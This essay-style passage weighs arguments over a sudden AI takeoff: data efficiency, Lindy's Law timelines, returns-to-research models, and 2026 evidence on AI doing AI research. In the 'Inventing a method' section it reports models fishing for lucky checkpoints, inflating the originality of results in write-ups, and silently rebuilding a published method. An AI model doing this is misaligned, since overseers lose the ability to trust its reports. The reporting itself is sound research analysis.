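The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests what a network can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The text includes speech to children, film subtitles and children's books. One test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The first winner, ELC-BERT, got about 85% of these right,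 roughly the same as the largest version of Llama 2, which had trained on two trillion tokens. A version of ELC-BERT trained on 10 million words got about 80%. Llama 2 did better on tests of general language understanding.

So a network can learn most of English grammar from about as much language as a child receives, and the factor of 100,000 exaggerates how inefficient networks are at that task. Developers need the rest of the text mainly for factual knowledge and harder skills. But ELC-BERT went through the same text hundreds of times, and nobody has built a model from 100 million words that can reason or hold a conversation as well as a 13-year-old.

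Counting words leaves out a child's other experience. Gwern Branwen examined the usual explanations for the gap in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) and found none of them satisfactory. Children also see, hear and touch things, but most of this input is repetitive, and people who are born deaf or blind often reason as well as anyone else. In the 2024 BabyLM contest, no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models. Children can also choose what to learn, which in theory could account for the whole gap, but they often choose badly. Branwen, for example, spent weeks as a child making a video-game character jump into the first pit to hear the sound it made.

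The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the child's brain before the child heard any words. On Yudkowsky's broad definition, that inheritance is architecture. The human brain is also much larger, with very roughly 100 trillion connections, nearly 600 times the number of weights in GPT-3. Branwen speculates that people learn from so little because their brains are enormous for the amount of data they receive, and suggests training networks of several trillion weights in large steps on small, varied datasets. Branwen rates this idea as unlikely. If it is right, matching human efficiency would take a very large network and a lot of hardware, not an undiscovered algorithm that runs on one graphics card.

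Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples, but they seem much worse at improving through long practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated board game, and reports little evidence that they learn from their mistakes. A method that fixed this would be valuable because a system could then learn fields that lack a large body of text. The comparison with children makes such a method plausible, but it doesn't show that the method is simple or that a small team could find it.

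### Would a new method arrive without warning?

One of Byrnes's readers objected that several newer network designs perform about as well as the transformer but not much better. This suggests that they share some limit and that most gains come from scale. Measurements of hybrids and state-space models broadly support this. Another reader replied that the limit might apply to the whole approach. This is a good answer because all of these designs learn by adjusting weights to predict text. If the cortex learns in another way, comparing these designs with each other will reveal little about it.

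In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, written in February 2026, Byrnes used the same pattern to support his own view. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have raised training efficiency less than tenfold. He relies partly on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that traced most of the measured gain to the transformer itself. He thinks researchers get close to the limits of an approach soon after they adopt it. If they did the same with a new approach, it would quickly go from unimpressive to very powerful, because no long series of small improvements would slow it down.

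This argument makes clever use of evidence that looks unfavourable to Byrnes, but he calls it fairly weak, and it leaves out much of what made language models useful. He lists better data, longer inputs and training by trial and reward as separate advances, and developers spent years on them. He replies that a brain-like system would not depend on training data in the same way and would be cheap enough to test quickly. That may be true, but nobody has built such a system to check.

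Ryan Greenblatt gave another reply: people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. He also expects a new ability to appear first in a system that uses a lot of compute, and to need less compute later. In 2025 he put the chance of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. He defined it as a small team with fewer than 32 H100s taking a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to the broader possibility that a new idea would bring at least two years of progress at once, before AI could do all AI research.

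Greenblatt thought the large existing investment in AI was evidence against Byrnes's view, since the classic scenario did not predict such investment in earlier, weaker systems. He counted it as only about two-to-one evidence, so someone who had been very confident of foom should still expect it. Byrnes answered that progress would be gradual only if some specific obstacle slowed it down. The obstacle would have to let a new method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he couldn't think of one that would do both.

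Greenblatt's position fits the history better, since AlexNet and the transformer both began with fairly modest gains. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a similar method could still cause a sudden jump when a large company tried it, in a data centre rather than a basement.

#### Are brains already close to the limit?

Byrnes and Yudkowsky both assume that a machine could think much more efficiently than a brain. Yudkowsky has argued that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its calculations. Jacob Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a computer could approach that physical minimum only by sacrificing speed, size or reliability, and that brains are already close to the best practical compromise. He also argues that evolution has reached similar solutions in many separate lineages and that AI researchers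 have now rediscovered them, so a vastly better design is unlikely to have escaped notice.

Cannell estimates that training a human-level system takes 10^24 to 10^26 operations. This limits how fast a system could redesign itself, because each new design needs a new training run. In 2023, he calculated that all the world's high-end AI chips together could do about 10^26 operations a day, and he assumed that each step up in ability takes ten times the compute of the last. If human level takes 10^26 operations, one step beyond it would take ten days, even using all of those chips. If it takes 10^24, the first two steps would together take just over a day, and the third would take another ten days. The world has many more chips now, which shortens these times.

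The energy argument is stronger against dramatically better hardware than against a better way to learn. A brain could use energy efficiently and still learn by a method that leaves room for improvement. A machine can also use far more energy than a brain can. Cannell's estimate of training compute is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's, though both based their figures on the brain. Since they disagree that much about a system that exists, we can't use either figure to determine what an undiscovered one would need.

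### How long might a new paradigm take?

Critics who doubt that language models can reach human level often conclude that dangerous AI must be a long way off, because it needs a new paradigm, meaning a basic change in how AI systems work. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against this inference in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last big advance, one version of the rule gives the chance that the next will come within *t* years as

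*P* = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is another nine years. The chance reaches 25% after a third of that time, or three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance of that size is 16 years, and the chance reaches 25% after about five. Even people who are sure a new paradigm is necessary should therefore take seriously the chance that it will arrive around 2030. Byrnes's own estimate in 2025 was 5 to 25 years.

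The rule is only a rough guide, since its only input about AI is the date of the last advance. In 2009, when the last advance on Alexander's list was from 1967, the rule would have given only a 2% chance of another within a year, but deep learning came in 2010. The rule now gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years. Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the rule suggests because the field has far more researchers than before, and AI systems can now help them.

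He adds that a new paradigm could have large effects soon after its discovery. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he attributes most of that time to building up compute, which leading companies now have. But Alexander does not predict foom. He expects companies to stay with language models while more compute keeps improving them, and to try other ideas only if progress stalls. The new method would then start at about the level the old one had reached and improve at a similar rate. This assumes that companies can choose when to switch, but if Byrnes is right about cost, a few academics could scale up the idea themselves before any large company became interested.

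### Could AI find the method itself?

Byrnes expects language models to help researchers only in the way other software tools do. If he is wrong, AI systems might discover his missing algorithm, or improve themselves so much in other ways that they don't need it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes the feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. It adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

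Researchers usually model this loop with a single number, *r*, for the returns to research. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *S* halves the compute needed for a given ability, and let *E* be all the research effort to date. The model assumes that

*S* ∝ *E*^*r*

so *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and effort accumulates twice as fast.

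If *r* = 2, doubling efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But the work goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes only 71% as long as the last (1.41/2). If *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, and at twice the speed it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which means less time when *r* is above 1 and more when *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

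| Time for each doubling, in months | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| All four | 31 | 48 | 180 |

With *r* = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Real software would reach some limit first, but growth would be explosive until then. Yudkowsky's *k*, the size of each round of self-improvement relative to the last, has a similar threshold at 1. He had to guess whether a self-improving AI would be above it, but researchers can try to estimate *r* from past progress.

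#### What the estimates say

The estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI looked for fields with good records of both effort and results, and estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a median of 1.2. They estimated that if AI took over all AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

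If *r* is 1.2, growth accelerates only gently. If the first doubling takes a year, the fifth still takes seven and a half months. But the starting speed matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling takes a month because millions of AI researchers are already at work, the entire explosion takes about nine months. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, experts disagree about how likely such a dramatic acceleration is.

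The model doesn't distinguish between architecture and content. Returns could exceed 1 because of a few deep insights or thousands of small fixes to training data. In the second case, the kind of progress Hanson described would produce the explosion Yudkowsky predicted.

#### Experiments need compute

The model treats research as thinking, but AI researchers also have to train networks to find out whether their ideas work. Suppose a project spends half its time thinking and programming, and the other half waiting for experiments. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the project would go at most twice as fast unless the researchers got more chips or needed fewer experiments.

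It is unclear how far better thinking can replace compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, studied spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, researchers could replace compute quite easily. In another, which accounted for the rising expense of experiments close to the size of leading models, researchers could hardly replace it at all. Both results rest on data from only four companies.

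Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements helped more at larger scale, so estimates of *r* based on them may be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. Forethought says the pattern can support arguments for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model. For example, an AI that found another improvement of this kind could get a large gain at once from chips its developer already had.

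OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August 2026, the compute going to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models soon made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had more experiments in mind than they had the compute to run, as one would expect if compute limits research.

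### How much AI research does AI already do?

In the evidence from 2026, AI systems were much better at fixing broken training runs, which mostly takes skill and patience, than at finding new learning algorithms, which takes insight.

#### Inventing a method

Epoch AI ran the most direct test of invention, asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Researchers compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

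Fable 5 found no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved 15%. This gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the network). In their write-ups, both models made their results look better and more original than they were.

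Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method from memory without saying so. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models also had trouble making the right idea work once they had it.

The test may be harsh, because Owen and Bye compare the models with a successful published paper rather than a typical attempt. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have found nothing. The test also covers only one problem. But the human method was a modest improvement within the existing paradigm. Byrnes expects a far larger discovery, and the models' failure is good evidence that they could not yet make one of that size by themselves.

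Other studies found similar weaknesses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models try to improve a training method without internet access. Some did much better than others, but all the successful ingredients resembled published ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) found that models' research ideas fall into a narrower set of patterns than people's.

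*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models often chose the same broad directions as the scientists but were much worse at proposing the specific approaches that researchers used. This comparison measures agreement with human researchers better than it measures insight, because a brilliant idea that no scientist published in 2026 would have scored badly.

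A proof checker could confirm the mathematical discoveries of the same year, but testing a training method takes hours of compute and gives a noisy result. That is how Sol and Fable 5 were able to mistake lucky results for progress, or pass them off as progress.

#### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a skill between invention and routine work. In each of eight open-ended tasks, a model received a research problem, designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so the models' own programming skill did not affect their scores. The main score was how much compute a model needed to match the best of the human experts who had tried the same task. Twenty-four experts took part, an average of three per task.

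The best expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the average expert. Since December 2025 this measure of efficiency had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If chips are the main limit on research, a model that learns as much from half the experiments has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. This weakens the argument that a shortage of compute must prevent an intelligence explosion.

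The same models' final scores continued to double about every 14.6 months, no faster than before, so newer models were reaching good results much sooner without reaching much better ones. Sherburn also supplied the problems, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise which problem is worth working on, which may be the hardest part of finding an entirely new way to learn.

#### Routine work

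The companies' own figures mostly concern work that people had already defined. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its research division used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. The agents were particularly good at fixing problems with research software, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

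In November, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These are large improvements in useful work, but none of the figures counts new ideas. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that it hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

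Anthropic's figures seem to describe something closer to independent research. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Leading a project is more than routine work, but the figure doesn't show whether the projects contained new ideas. The company also reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, which measures how much work Claude does rather than its insight.

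If AI were finding many new algorithms, public records of algorithms should be improving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no appreciable acceleration in those records. METR called this a puzzle, because a simple system had made progress on all five optimisation problems its developers tried in January, and companies often announce efficiency gains found by their own AI. Some of those gains may be secret. The speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic could also have come from making many small improvements faster, without any new insight of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

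Anthropic has made a similar distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the company said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That small percentage can still include the most important decisions. Abandoning language models for an unproven kind of learner, for example, would be a single decision, and Claude's incremental work would follow it.
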